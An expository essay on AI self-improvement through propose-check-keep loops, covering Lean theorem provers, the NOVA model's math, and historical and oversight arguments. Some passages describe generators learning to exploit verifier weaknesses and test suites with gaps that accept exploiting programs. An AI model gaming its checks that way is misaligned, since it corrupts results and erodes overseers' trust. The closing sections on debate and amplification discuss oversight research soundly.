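# Self-improvement by accumulating verified results, and whether it can exceed its builders

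## The claim and the question about builders

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system's improvements increase its ability to make further improvements. In one form, the system proposes results, accumulates those that pass a check, and uses them to find and check more. Systems that do this now exist. People have disputed since the nineteenth century whether a machine can go beyond what its builders put into it.

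A single pass is easiest to follow in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *Seed-Prover* (2025), a paper by ByteDance's Seed AI4Math group on a theorem-proving model of the same name, gives a toy example of proving that 1 + 2 = 3. The prover first writes two lemmas, or small preliminary theorems, that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, and Lean accepts both. The proof of the goal is then one line that cites both lemmas by name and leaves the rest to an arithmetic routine.

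On hard competition problems, the same system starts with about 5,000 conjectures and an empty pool of lemmas. It tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, adds the proved ones to the pool, and uses them to propose more conjectures. After some days the pool holds several thousand facts, and the system uses a few hundred of the most promising in its attempt to prove the main problem. It needed this process for two of the problems it proved from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

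In September 2026 Anthropic published a much larger case, the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents running its model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days. They proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They had also been duplicating one another's work, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, the platform that solved these problems. Prove2Me kept a shared graph of statements that agents could search in ordinary language, so they could reuse a theorem instead of proving it again. The mathematics was old, since the agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, and a researcher occasionally told them which part to tackle next.

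In such a system, a generator proposes candidates and a verifier accepts or rejects them. The verifier can be a formal one such as Lean, which applies explicit logical rules mechanically, or it can be a test suite, an experiment or a person. It can also be a learned judge, a model trained or prompted to score candidates, though its verdicts carry no guarantee. A sound verifier never accepts a bad candidate, and a complete one never rejects a good one. The false-acceptance rate is the share of bad candidates that the verifier accepts. Accepted results go into the library, where later steps can use them as premises, tools or training data. The Fermat agents used their library for premises. ByteDance also trained its model on Lean's verdicts, with a reward of one for a proved statement and zero otherwise, so successful proofs changed the generator as well.

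### The argument in five premises

The claim that such a system can compound its way past its builders needs five things to be true.

1. The generator can reach results that the system does not yet have.
2. The verifier is trustworthy enough for the system to build on what it accepts.
3. Accepted results make later ones easier to find or to check.
4. The fixed rules leave enough room. These are the standards of acceptance, the permitted kinds of change and the limits on resources that the system may not alter.
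5. Returns do not shrink so fast that progress stalls below the builders' level.

If all five hold, the system should exceed its builders given enough time and computing power. If one fails badly enough, the system has a ceiling, and the remaining questions are how high it is and whether people can raise it from outside.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model much of this mathematically. A generator samples candidates from a probability distribution, a verifier filters them, and training on the accepted ones shifts the distribution for the next round. They prove that under certain conditions the loop eventually finds everything in a finite domain, and they work out what happens when those conditions fail. The generator may stop producing anything new, for instance because training has tilted it towards its own early successes. The system may forget earlier results. The verifier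 may reject valid results or accept invalid ones. False acceptances become a bigger problem as the system succeeds, because new valid results become rare among the candidates once the easy discoveries are gone. Even a small false-acceptance rate can then add errors to the library faster than discoveries.

The model also quantifies diminishing returns. Suppose valid results are ranked from easiest to hardest, and the chance of finding each one falls as a power of its rank, with an exponent α greater than 1. Finding D distinct results then takes a number of attempts proportional to D^α. With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as many attempts. Discoveries never stop, but each new one takes more attempts on average than the one before.

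How much this weakens the case for compounding depends on how much accepted results help produce later ones. Avestimehr and colleagues derive the law for a generator that training keeps close to a fixed starting distribution, so accepted results can improve the odds of later ones only by a bounded factor. In their retraining model, a candidate that starts with zero probability also stays at zero. Such candidates have to come from combining results, mutation, wider exploration or people. A believer in compounding can reply that lemmas let later proofs combine earlier results. With a good lemma, a proof that no amount of sampling would have produced can take only a few lines. So the premise about returns is hard to judge apart from the premise about accumulation.

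### What counts as exceeding the builders

In the weakest sense, a system exceeds its builders by outdoing them in one domain. Systems have long done this. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, improved by playing against itself until it beat the best human players. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call this narrow superhuman intelligence and point out that such self-play cannot by itself discover new science, which requires combining insights from distant fields and acting over many timescales.

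A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest, and most people have this in mind when they ask how far the loop can go. Going from a single domain to nearly all of them is a large step, because getting better at Go or number theory does not by itself make a program better at designing programs. Unless some of the gain carries over, the improvement stays within the original domain.

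In the most demanding sense, a system exceeds its builders only if it outperforms all of humanity working together. One test would be to give all eight billion people a year to collaborate on a task and see whether the system does better. Building a modern AI system takes large organisations, a supply chain of specialised factories and a written record that millions of people produced, so a machine could surpass each individual engineer and still fall short of what engineers achieve together. Running many copies of the machine might make up the difference, though the Fermat project suggests that copies alone are not enough, since its agents failed until they had a shared record of the work.

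That project also shows that the breadth of a task and the choice of comparison are separate questions. Mathematicians had been working towards a formal proof for years, including through a community effort that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started in 2024, and they expected to need years more. The agents outpaced this organised community, but only in one narrow task. They also had the community's own proof to work from and built on Mathlib, the library of Lean mathematics that people had already written.

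### Fixed standards and revised ones

Improvement is bounded when a system gets better by a fixed standard, such as winning at Go, and open-ended when the system also revises the standard. The difference matters because a fixed standard is often a proxy, a measurable score used in place of the quality people want, and a system can keep improving its score after the quality has stopped rising.

Researchers also use "open-ended" in another sense. For Hughes and colleagues, a system is open-ended, from the point of view of some observer, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the item produced at time T after seeing everything up to time t. The two conditions, with E for the expected value, are:

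- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes any given later item easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, nothing is left to learn. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of static fails on learnability, because learning the earlier kinds doesn't help with the next. AlphaGo passes both tests for a human observer, because experts learn from its play and it keeps finding strategies that beat them.

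AlphaGo is open-ended by this definition, even though the rules of Go never changed. A fixed standard can evidently yield surprises for a long time, though not necessarily forever. Hughes and colleagues also discuss AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

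Fixed rules do not prevent a system from revising its standards either, because some rules can govern how others change. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) asked how a machine's rules could change as it learns if they already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that those rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser rules with temporary validity, an arrangement he compared to the Constitution of the United States. A system might similarly rewrite its methods, tests and working goals under an amendment procedure that it cannot change. The Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite helps, is one attempt to make this idea precise.

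Lean determines what counts as a proof, but not which statements are worth proving. The Fermat proof rests on Lean's three standard axioms. People chose the target for that project, whereas an open-ended mathematician would have to choose its own targets.

### From Lovelace's objection to the intelligence explosion

The oldest argument against machines exceeding their builders comes from the notes Ada Lovelace added to her 1843 English translation of Luigi Menabrea's memoir on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine has "no pretensions" to originate anything and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing thought this was a fair account of the evidence she had, but that it didn't show what machines in general could do. He answered the objection that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can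 be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught.

His better reply is that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out what they would do. He granted that a critic could credit the surprise to him rather than to the machine. But he said the objection rests on the false assumption that someone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Anyone can read Lean's axioms in a few minutes, but the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took centuries to find. A builder can supply every rule a machine follows and still learn a great deal from their consequences.

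Turing also compared the compounding of ideas to a reaction in an atomic pile. He suggested that most minds are like a pile below critical size, where each idea put in produces, on average, less than one in return. A few minds are "supercritical", and one idea sets off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, and acknowledged that the comparison was not proof.

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, raised the question about builders in a 1952 paper, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* He wanted to know whether a machine could arrive at a deeper strategy than its designer had. He set aside machines that win only by examining more moves than their designer can.

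Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, argued that a designer can get far more selection out of a machine than he puts in, by choosing a criterion and leaving the machine to search for whatever meets it. Any random source can produce ideas, he argued, but the power to select the right one is rare. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given short equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. To the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, he replied with the example of a man who chooses between two plumbers, a one-bit selection. The man's secretary then finds the chosen plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. Both have picked the same plumber, but the man's small selection led to his secretary's much larger one.

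The difficulty is the length of the search. If an answer has a thousand parts with a hundred options each, testing whole answers can take up to 100^1000 trials. If each part can be tested separately, 100,000 trials are enough, which take little more than a day at one per second. Ashby thought that real problems often break up in this way, at least partly, and that knowledge from problems already solved shortens the search further. A prover that settles one lemma at a time shortens its search in the same way.

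Amplification depends on information, however. The secretary can select so well because she has a directory. Ashby's 1961 paper *What is an intelligent machine?* states the general limit that people and machines can select better than chance only if they have received and processed the information required. The chess-player gets its information from experience. According to the introduction to the reprinted papers, a machine that learns from its own experience can come to show more design than its designer gave it, because the environment has also shaped its design. Krippendorff explains in *Intelligence Amplification* that a programmer who lists all the good moves holds the machine to his own level, but can avoid this limit by having it generate alternatives and remember what worked.

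Ashby's limit matters more in some subjects than in others. In mathematics, theorems follow from the axioms, so a closed loop (one that receives no new information or judgment from outside) can in principle keep finding them. The available processing limits how many it finds. How a new drug acts in the body cannot be derived from a library of proofs, so the loop needs an outside signal, meaning information the system did not produce itself, such as an experimental result.

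The statistician Irving John Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, took the argument furthest. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He developed the idea more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

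Good assumes a lot in this short argument. He compares the machine with individuals, although teams design machines. He doesn't explain how anyone would tell that a new design was better, which is the verifier's job. He also doesn't specify how much better each machine would be than the last. Ever smaller improvements could continue indefinitely without an explosion, and whether the gains accelerate or level off is the subject of later growth models. Finally, he starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone. He only guesses at how to reach that point, suggesting that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent.

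## How the loop of proposing, checking, keeping and retraining works

The NOVA model of Avestimehr and colleagues treats discovery as repeated sampling. The space X contains every candidate the system might write down, and its subset K contains the valid results. In mathematics, X could be all possible Lean files and K the correct proofs among them. The generator in round t is a probability distribution Q_t over X, so Q_t(k) is the chance that a single attempt produces the result k. The verifier accepts a valid result with probability r and an invalid candidate with probability δ, the false-acceptance rate.

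In each round, the generator draws N candidates independently, and the verifier accepts or rejects each one. The accepted candidates, including any accepted by mistake, join the library. Training on the enlarged library then turns Q_t into Q_{t+1}. This retraining complicates the analysis because what the system happens to find in one round changes what it is likely to find in the next.

Each candidate the generator produces is either a valid result that the library lacks (with probability M), a valid result it already has (A), or invalid (U). As long as repeats within a batch are rare, a round of N candidates yields about N × r × M new results. With N = 10,000, r = 0.9 and M = 0.001, that is about nine. Each discovery moves some probability from M to A, so discoveries by themselves slow the loop down.

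The values of r and δ depend on the subject. For formal proofs checked in Lean, δ is zero and r is one. Simulations and laboratory tests of new molecules make errors in both directions. A scientific hypothesis may take years to test, in which case r is close to zero and a system working alone accumulates almost nothing.

### When the loop finds everything

Avestimehr and colleagues prove that the library will, with probability one, end up containing all the valid results and nothing else, provided that K is finite, the library starts without errors, and four conditions hold:

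- The system never loses a valid result that it has found. Otherwise it forgets, and has to find the same things again.
- For every valid result still missing, the chances of generating it add up to infinity over the rounds to come. Otherwise exploration can fail, and some results may never turn up.
- The verifier accepts every valid result with at least some fixed probability above zero. Otherwise the generator may keep producing a good result that never gets into the library.
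- The verifier never accepts an invalid candidate. Otherwise errors contaminate the library.

The condition about exposure is the least obvious. Suppose the chance of generating a certain theorem is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. These chances shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so the loop is certain to produce the theorem eventually. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only 1/2, and there is about a 58% chance that the loop never produces the theorem, however long it runs.

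A verifier can reject 99% of good proofs and the loop will still find everything, though about a hundred times more slowly. But if the verifier accepts even one bad candidate in a million, the kept results are no longer guaranteed to be correct.

The theorem gives no time limit, so "eventually" may mean far longer than anyone can wait. In an infinite domain such as mathematics, the system eventually finds each particular theorem but never completes the library. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates one may still do well.

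### What the generator can reach

Exposure fails completely for results the generator cannot produce. Much training only multiplies each candidate's probability by some factor and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With such training, the library can never contain a result that the first generator had no chance of producing. This is the support barrier, named after the "support" of a distribution, the set of outcomes with probability above zero.

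Taken literally, the barrier excludes almost nothing for a language model. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the softmax function, which turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, gives every possible next word or word fragment some chance. Every finite text therefore has some chance, including proofs far beyond the model's ability. The practical limit is effective reach, which is whether a success is likely within the number of attempts the system can make. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, then n attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s at one in a million, 8,192 attempts have less than a 1% chance of producing a success. Even 8,192 failures in a row establish with 95% confidence only that s is below about 1 in 2,700.

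Reweighting can extend a model's effective reach without changing its support. Let c be the total probability of the correct answers to a question. In the idealised case that Wu and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β, so the total becomes e^β·c / (1 − c + e^β·c). If c is 1 in 10,000 and e^β is 1,000, the total rises to about 1 in 11. But this calculation treats the whole distribution as known. Real training learns from samples, so it gets no reward until it draws a correct answer. Experimental results differ on how much it widens a model's reach.

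A system might get further by combining things it can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to perform each step of a solution from its chance of producing the whole solution. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time, independently, completes all of them about once in 38,000 attempts. Qu found that small models able to perform every step reliably could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of training on combinations of steps, the models produced solutions that could be rewarded, and they then improved substantially.

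*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of algebra problems. After a model had trained on two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended its skill to chains of three to five parts. Without that earlier training, the model made no progress, even though it had the separate skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. Qu's distinction may explain the conflict, since the outcome should depend on whether the model ever samples a complete combination during training.

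Human help can also widen the loop's reach. Avestimehr and colleagues express its contribution as a product of three factors: how much guidance raises M, how much human review raises the acceptance of good results, and how much people's own candidates add. If a mathematician suggests an approach that raises M from 0.0001 to 0.001, the loop makes discoveries ten times as fast. When M is small, they recommend using human time for guidance, because more samples from a depleted region mostly repeat what is already in the library. Who widens the reach matters to whether the system can exceed its builders. If people have to supply every new direction, its progress depends on their ideas, however quickly it exploits them.

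### Lock-in and anchoring

A result can begin within reach and then drift out of it. To show how, Avestimehr and colleagues specify a retraining rule. Each candidate x gets a score s_t(x), for instance one if it is in the library and zero if it isn't. The next generator is the distribution Q that maximises

η·E_Q[s_t] − KL(Q‖Q_t) − λ·KL(Q‖B).

Here E_Q[s_t] is the average score under Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. B is a fixed base distribution, such as the original pretrained model. The number η sets how strongly training favours high-scoring candidates, and λ sets how strongly it pulls the generator back towards B. The solution is

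Q_{t+1}(x) = Q_t(x)^ρ · B(x)^{1−ρ} · e^{γ·s_t(x)} / Z_t,

where ρ = 1/(1+λ), γ = η/(1+λ), and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one.

Without anchoring, λ is zero and B drops out. Compare an accepted result i with a valid result k that the system hasn't found. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z_t and leaves

Q_{t+1}(k)/Q_{t+1}(i) = [Q_t(k)/Q_t(i)] · e^{−η(s_t(i) − s_t(k))}.

If i always scores at least Δ more than k, the ratio is multiplied by at most e^{−ηΔ} each round. The chances of generating k then add up to a finite number, as in the example with 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so k may never appear, which is called lock-in. Suppose k starts out one hundredth as likely as i, the ratio halves each round, and each round draws ten candidates. Over all future rounds, k appears at most 0.2 times on average, so it has at least an 80% chance of never appearing. Drawing more candidates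 per round would make k more likely to appear, but running the loop for longer would make almost no difference.

With anchoring, λ is above zero. Let h_t(x) = log(Q_t(x)/B(x)), which measures how far training has moved a candidate from its base probability. For any two candidates,

h_{t+1}(x) − h_{t+1}(y) = ρ·[h_t(x) − h_t(y)] + γ·[s_t(x) − s_t(y)].

Because ρ is below one, each round shrinks the old distortion before adding a new one. If scores never differ by more than L, the accumulated distortion settles at or below γL/(1−ρ), which equals ηL/λ. It follows that

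e^{−C}·B(x) ≤ Q_t(x) ≤ e^{C}·B(x),

where C is the larger of the initial distortion and ηL/λ. If the generator starts at B, with η = 2, λ = 1 and L = 1, then C = 2, and no candidate ever falls below about a seventh of its base probability. This floor guarantees continued exposure. If the other three conditions also hold, the loop eventually finds every valid result in a finite domain to which B gives some chance.

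Anchoring also limits how much training can raise a candidate's probability. In the same example, no candidate can become more than about seven times as likely as it was under B, so a proof that starts at one in a trillion remains too unlikely to find in practice. Weakening the anchor until C = 20 would let training multiply a probability by almost 500 million, but undiscovered results could then become less likely by the same factor, so the guarantee would still hold but be too weak to be useful.

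*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) derives a similar trade-off for planning tasks. Without a KL penalty, the variety of a model's outputs keeps falling. A penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy and can limit how much a weak base model improves. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. It compares anchoring with replay, which rehearses correct solutions found during training, on a model with half a billion parameters. On PantryPlan, a task where the initial model already gave varied answers, strong anchoring preserved more variety than replay and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts, 82.5% against 79.7%. On MathIR, a mathematical task, anchoring of the same strength solved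 20.7%, against 81.6% for replay. How well anchoring works evidently depends on the model to which the generator is anchored.

### False acceptances near the frontier

Now suppose the verifier sometimes accepts invalid candidates. A round adds about N × r × M new valid results and N × δ × U invalid ones, so the bad share of the new entries is

δU / (rM + δU).

The table uses a false-acceptance rate of 0.001, an invalid mass U of 0.9 and a true-acceptance rate r of 0.9. The last column gives the highest false-acceptance rate that would keep the bad share at or below 10%.

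| New valid mass M | Bad share of new entries | Highest tolerable false-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 9% | 1 in 900 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 91% | 1 in 90,000 |

The three rows differ only in the supply of new valid results; the verifier is equally good in each. A generator that learned to produce fewer invalid candidates would offset some of the effect of a smaller supply. The formula covers only new entries, so a library with a long clean history can stay mostly correct for a while after the quality of new entries falls. With a perfectly sound verifier, the bad share is zero however small M gets, which gives formal proof a great advantage for long accumulation.

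Elsewhere, better checking costs more. Avestimehr and colleagues consider a verifier whose false-acceptance rate falls as a power of the computing effort spent on each candidate. If the rate is inversely proportional to effort, moving from the top row's tolerance to the bottom row's takes a hundred times as much checking per candidate. On a fixed budget the system can then check far fewer candidates, just when good ones are hardest to find. Retraining makes matters worse, because a false entry with a high score becomes more likely to recur. Anchoring limits that effect but doesn't remove the entry. (Model collapse, in which models degrade by training on their own outputs, is a related problem.)

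The formula treats δ as fixed, but a generator that learns from the verifier's responses can raise it. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, note that a verifier may be reliable on isolated candidates and still accumulate false acceptances as the generator finds the verifier's weaknesses. Their proposed procedure compares the verifier's recent scores on a new candidate with its scores on known bad candidates from past runs, where a trusted but resource-intensive check labelled every candidate. It accepts the new candidate only if the evidence is strong enough to keep the expected share of bad candidates among those accepted below a chosen level.

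The guarantee holds no matter how the generator adapts within a run, but it assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Retraining the generator between runs would generally violate that assumption. Hegazy and colleagues tested the procedure on protein design, using a fast structure predictor as the verifier and the slower AlphaFold 3 as the trusted check. A loop with a weak verifier can therefore control its errors, but it needs labels from a better verifier, and probably fresh ones as it retrains the generator.

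### What discoveries cost

Even with perfect checking, finding D different results takes on the order of D^α draws, because the generator keeps producing results it has already found. As before, the chance of drawing the result of rank j falls as j^−α. After E accepted valid draws, counting repeats, that result has appeared about E·j^−α times on average, up to a constant. This average is at least one for ranks up to roughly E^(1/α), so D grows in proportion to E^(1/α), which means that E grows in proportion to D^α. Doubling the number of discoveries therefore takes four times as many draws when α = 2 and about 2.3 times as many when α = 1.2.

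The law also implies that if the available computing power doubles every year, the number of discoveries can double only every α years. Avestimehr and colleagues illustrate the range with unmeasured placeholder values for the exponent α, from 2 for elementary mathematics down to 1.05 for open problems. A low exponent wouldn't make open problems easy, because it describes only how the required computing power grows with the number of discoveries, and the first discovery may already require an extremely large amount.

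Anchored retraining can reduce the work required by a constant factor, but it cannot change α, because B determines that exponent. The system could avoid these diminishing returns only if accepted results changed the order of difficulty, so that proving the right lemmas made the millionth-easiest theorem one of the easiest.

The law holds only if a steady share of candidates is valid and accepted, and the domain is far from exhausted. It also gives every discovery equal weight, so a minor lemma counts as much as a theorem that opens up a new field.

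### Closed systems and Socratic learning

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar ingredients. He considers an agent inside a closed system and an observer outside who judges its performance. The observer's verdicts cannot enter the system, so the agent has to learn from internal proxies such as a reward function or a critic. When the agent's outputs become its later inputs and both are language, he calls the process Socratic learning. It needs three things:

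- feedback that is informative and stays aligned with the observer's judgment;
- coverage, meaning that the agent keeps generating varied enough data everywhere the observer cares about;
- scale, meaning enough computing power and memory.

If all three hold, Schaul argues, the agent can go far beyond its initial data. As an example, he imagines a system with Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection of lemmas. The agent would earn a reward for each new verified proof, learn to write more reusable lemmas, and eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote. Schaul makes this argument in a position paper and does not prove it. He also sets aside the amount of computing required by assuming that computing power keeps growing.

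Schaul's coverage corresponds closely to NOVA's continued exposure, and his scale to its cost law. The two accounts differ most on feedback. NOVA takes the set of valid results as given and describes the verifier by its error rates. Schaul sees a harder problem, which is that the proxy may stop matching what the observer wants as the agent changes. The agent corrects its behaviour using the proxy's feedback and has no way to correct that feedback. He acknowledges that his Lean example mostly avoids this problem.

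Schaul's proposed solution is to have the agent play many "language games", each with explicit rules and a score. A reliable score is easier to design for a narrow game than for everything at once, and a "meta-critic" only has to judge which games are worth playing. But he concedes that when the agent invents and selects its own games, the overall process has no well-defined feedback, and he leaves open whether a substitute such as learning progress would be enough.

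*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) appears to contradict Schaul, arguing that a loop that trains only on its own output cannot systematically gain information about its target. It describes a case in which a judge that had to infer its own grading criteria became less reliable, although the outputs it graded stayed the same. The disagreement is largely about what "closed" means. The paper counts a fixed, independent verifier as an external signal, whereas Schaul places the verifier inside the system. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) likewise treats game rules and formal checking as stable external structure, even when people supply almost none of the data. Under either definition, the loop needs a standard that does not shift as the generator changes.

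*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, finds that demonstrated self-improvement tends to be stronger when the evaluator is stronger. Formal verifiers are the strongest evaluators, and a model's assessment of its own work is the weakest. Nearly all the papers study improvement against a fixed evaluator, so there is little evidence about systems that also change the standards they are evaluated by.

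NOVA does not cover such systems either, because its set of valid results never changes. It cannot represent a new concept or kind of measurement that changes which questions people ask. Some of its other simplifications make the loop look better than it is. For example, the contamination formula assumes that the verifier's errors are independent, but a test suite with a gap can accept every program that exploits the gap.

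NOVA probably makes the loop look weaker than it is, because it treats results as separate items and lets the library influence the generator only through retraining. A real prover can also cite a lemma directly, without any change to its weights. The general framework permits any rule for updating the generator, so it does not exclude such gains, but the cost law holds only while the chances of finding results still follow a power law.

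## How a simple check can vet a more capable producer

NOVA's theorem does not require the verifier to be as capable as the generator; only the verifier's error rates matter. For many questions, checking an answer takes far less ability than finding it, so a verifier can judge answers it could not have produced. People who make the common objection that a system cannot rise above its verifier often overlook this. They are right, however, that the verifier limits compounding. If it can't distinguish an excellent result from a plausible mistake, selecting with it cannot take the system past the level at which the two look alike.

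### Finding and checking

Eric Temple Bell told a story about a 1903 mathematics meeting where Frank Nelson Cole walked to the blackboard and worked out 2^67 − 1. Cole then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same number, and sat down without a word. He said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone in the room who could do long multiplication could confirm his answer, including people who would never have found it.

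Complexity theory generalizes this idea. A family of yes-or-no questions belongs to the class NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether a number has a factor below some bound, where the certificate is the factor. Another is whether a statement has a formal proof within a given number of pages, where the certificate is the proof.

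The check doesn't depend on where the certificate came from, so it works even when the source is untrusted. It does require that a short certificate exists, and someone still has to find it. The definition also doesn't guarantee that finding a certificate is harder than checking one. Most computer scientists believe that some NP questions are much harder to answer than to check, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. Factoring might turn out to be easy on ordinary computers, and it would be easy on a large enough quantum computer.

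Multiplying large matrices, which are square tables of numbers, has now been proved to take more operations than checking the result. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4). Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Checking a proposed product takes only about n² operations, using a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. To test whether A times B equals C, the verifier picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, each trial exposes the error with probability at least one half, so the chance that 20 trials all miss it is at most about one in a million. The gap between multiplying and checking doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture,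 but it is modest, roughly a factor of ten for matrices with 10,000 rows if one ignores constants.

### Questioning a stronger prover

Some claims have no known short certificate. For example, a list of 4,812 solutions to a logical formula proves that the formula has at least that many, but not that there are no others. An interactive proof replaces the certificate with a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The verifier can do only quick computations, but it can toss coins and ask questions. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may give false answers. An honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim, but no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a very small probability.

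In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that such conversations can settle, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer using memory that grows as a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most researchers believe, much more, such as the question of which player can force a win in many board games.

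A small example illustrates sumcheck, the method behind the theorem. Suppose a prover claims that the values of f(x, y) = x + xy + 2y add up to 8 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 7. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The correct formula is 3x + 2, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 7, so to support the claim of 8 the prover has to send a different formula, such as 4x + 2.

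The verifier then picks a random value for x, say 10. The false formula gives 42 where the true one gives 32, so the prover now has to defend another false total, f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 42. It sends 10 + 22y as its formula for f(10, y), and the values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 42. The verifier picks y = 5, for which this formula gives 120. It computes f(10, 5) itself, gets 70, and rejects the claim.

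With two variables, the verifier could have added up the four cases itself. With 100 variables there are 2^100 cases, but the conversation still takes only 100 rounds. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime p. If no variable appears with a power above d, a false formula agrees with the true one at no more than d of the p possible values, so each round adds at most d/p to the chance that a false claim goes undetected. With d = 3 and p around 10^18, the total chance over 100 rounds is below one in 10^15.

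This guarantee requires coin tosses that the prover cannot predict and a question precise enough to turn into a formula whose final value the verifier can compute. Under these conditions, IP = PSPACE shows that a weak verifier can reliably detect false claims from a much stronger prover. The theorem doesn't provide such a prover, and it sets no limit on the computation the prover needs, which may be far beyond any real machine.

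### Debate and amplification

Some questions, such as whether a business plan is sound, can't be expressed as polynomials. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed getting a similar effect from arguments in ordinary language. Two models defend opposing answers and take turns making short statements. A less capable judge then decides which model gave more true and useful information.

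A board game illustrates why a short exchange might be enough. Proving that White can force a win from a given position within 50 moves requires covering every possible reply by Black, which takes an astronomical number of lines of play. But if two perfect players play a single game from that position, the result gives the answer, and the judge needs to know only the rules. Similarly, in a debate, one side attacks the weakest part of the other's argument, the other defends it, and they continue until they reach a disagreement the judge can check. In the idealised terms of complexity theory, Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who hears one side can settle questions in NP, and a judge who hears two optimal debaters can settle those in PSPACE. For real debates, they had to assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

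*Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018), by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, proposed iterated amplification, which strengthens the overseer instead. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. Training then teaches the model to produce the combined answer directly, and the next round starts from this stronger model. If each question splits into ten, six rounds let a single answer draw on a million steps, each of which a person could handle.

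Amplification assumes that hard questions split this way and that errors stay under control. If one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong, a 1% error rate per part becomes nearly 10% when a question is split into ten parts, and 63% when each of those is split into ten more. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding shortest paths, and the model learned them about as well as it did when trained on correct answers. Those tasks split cleanly, but it is less clear that a scientific intuition would.

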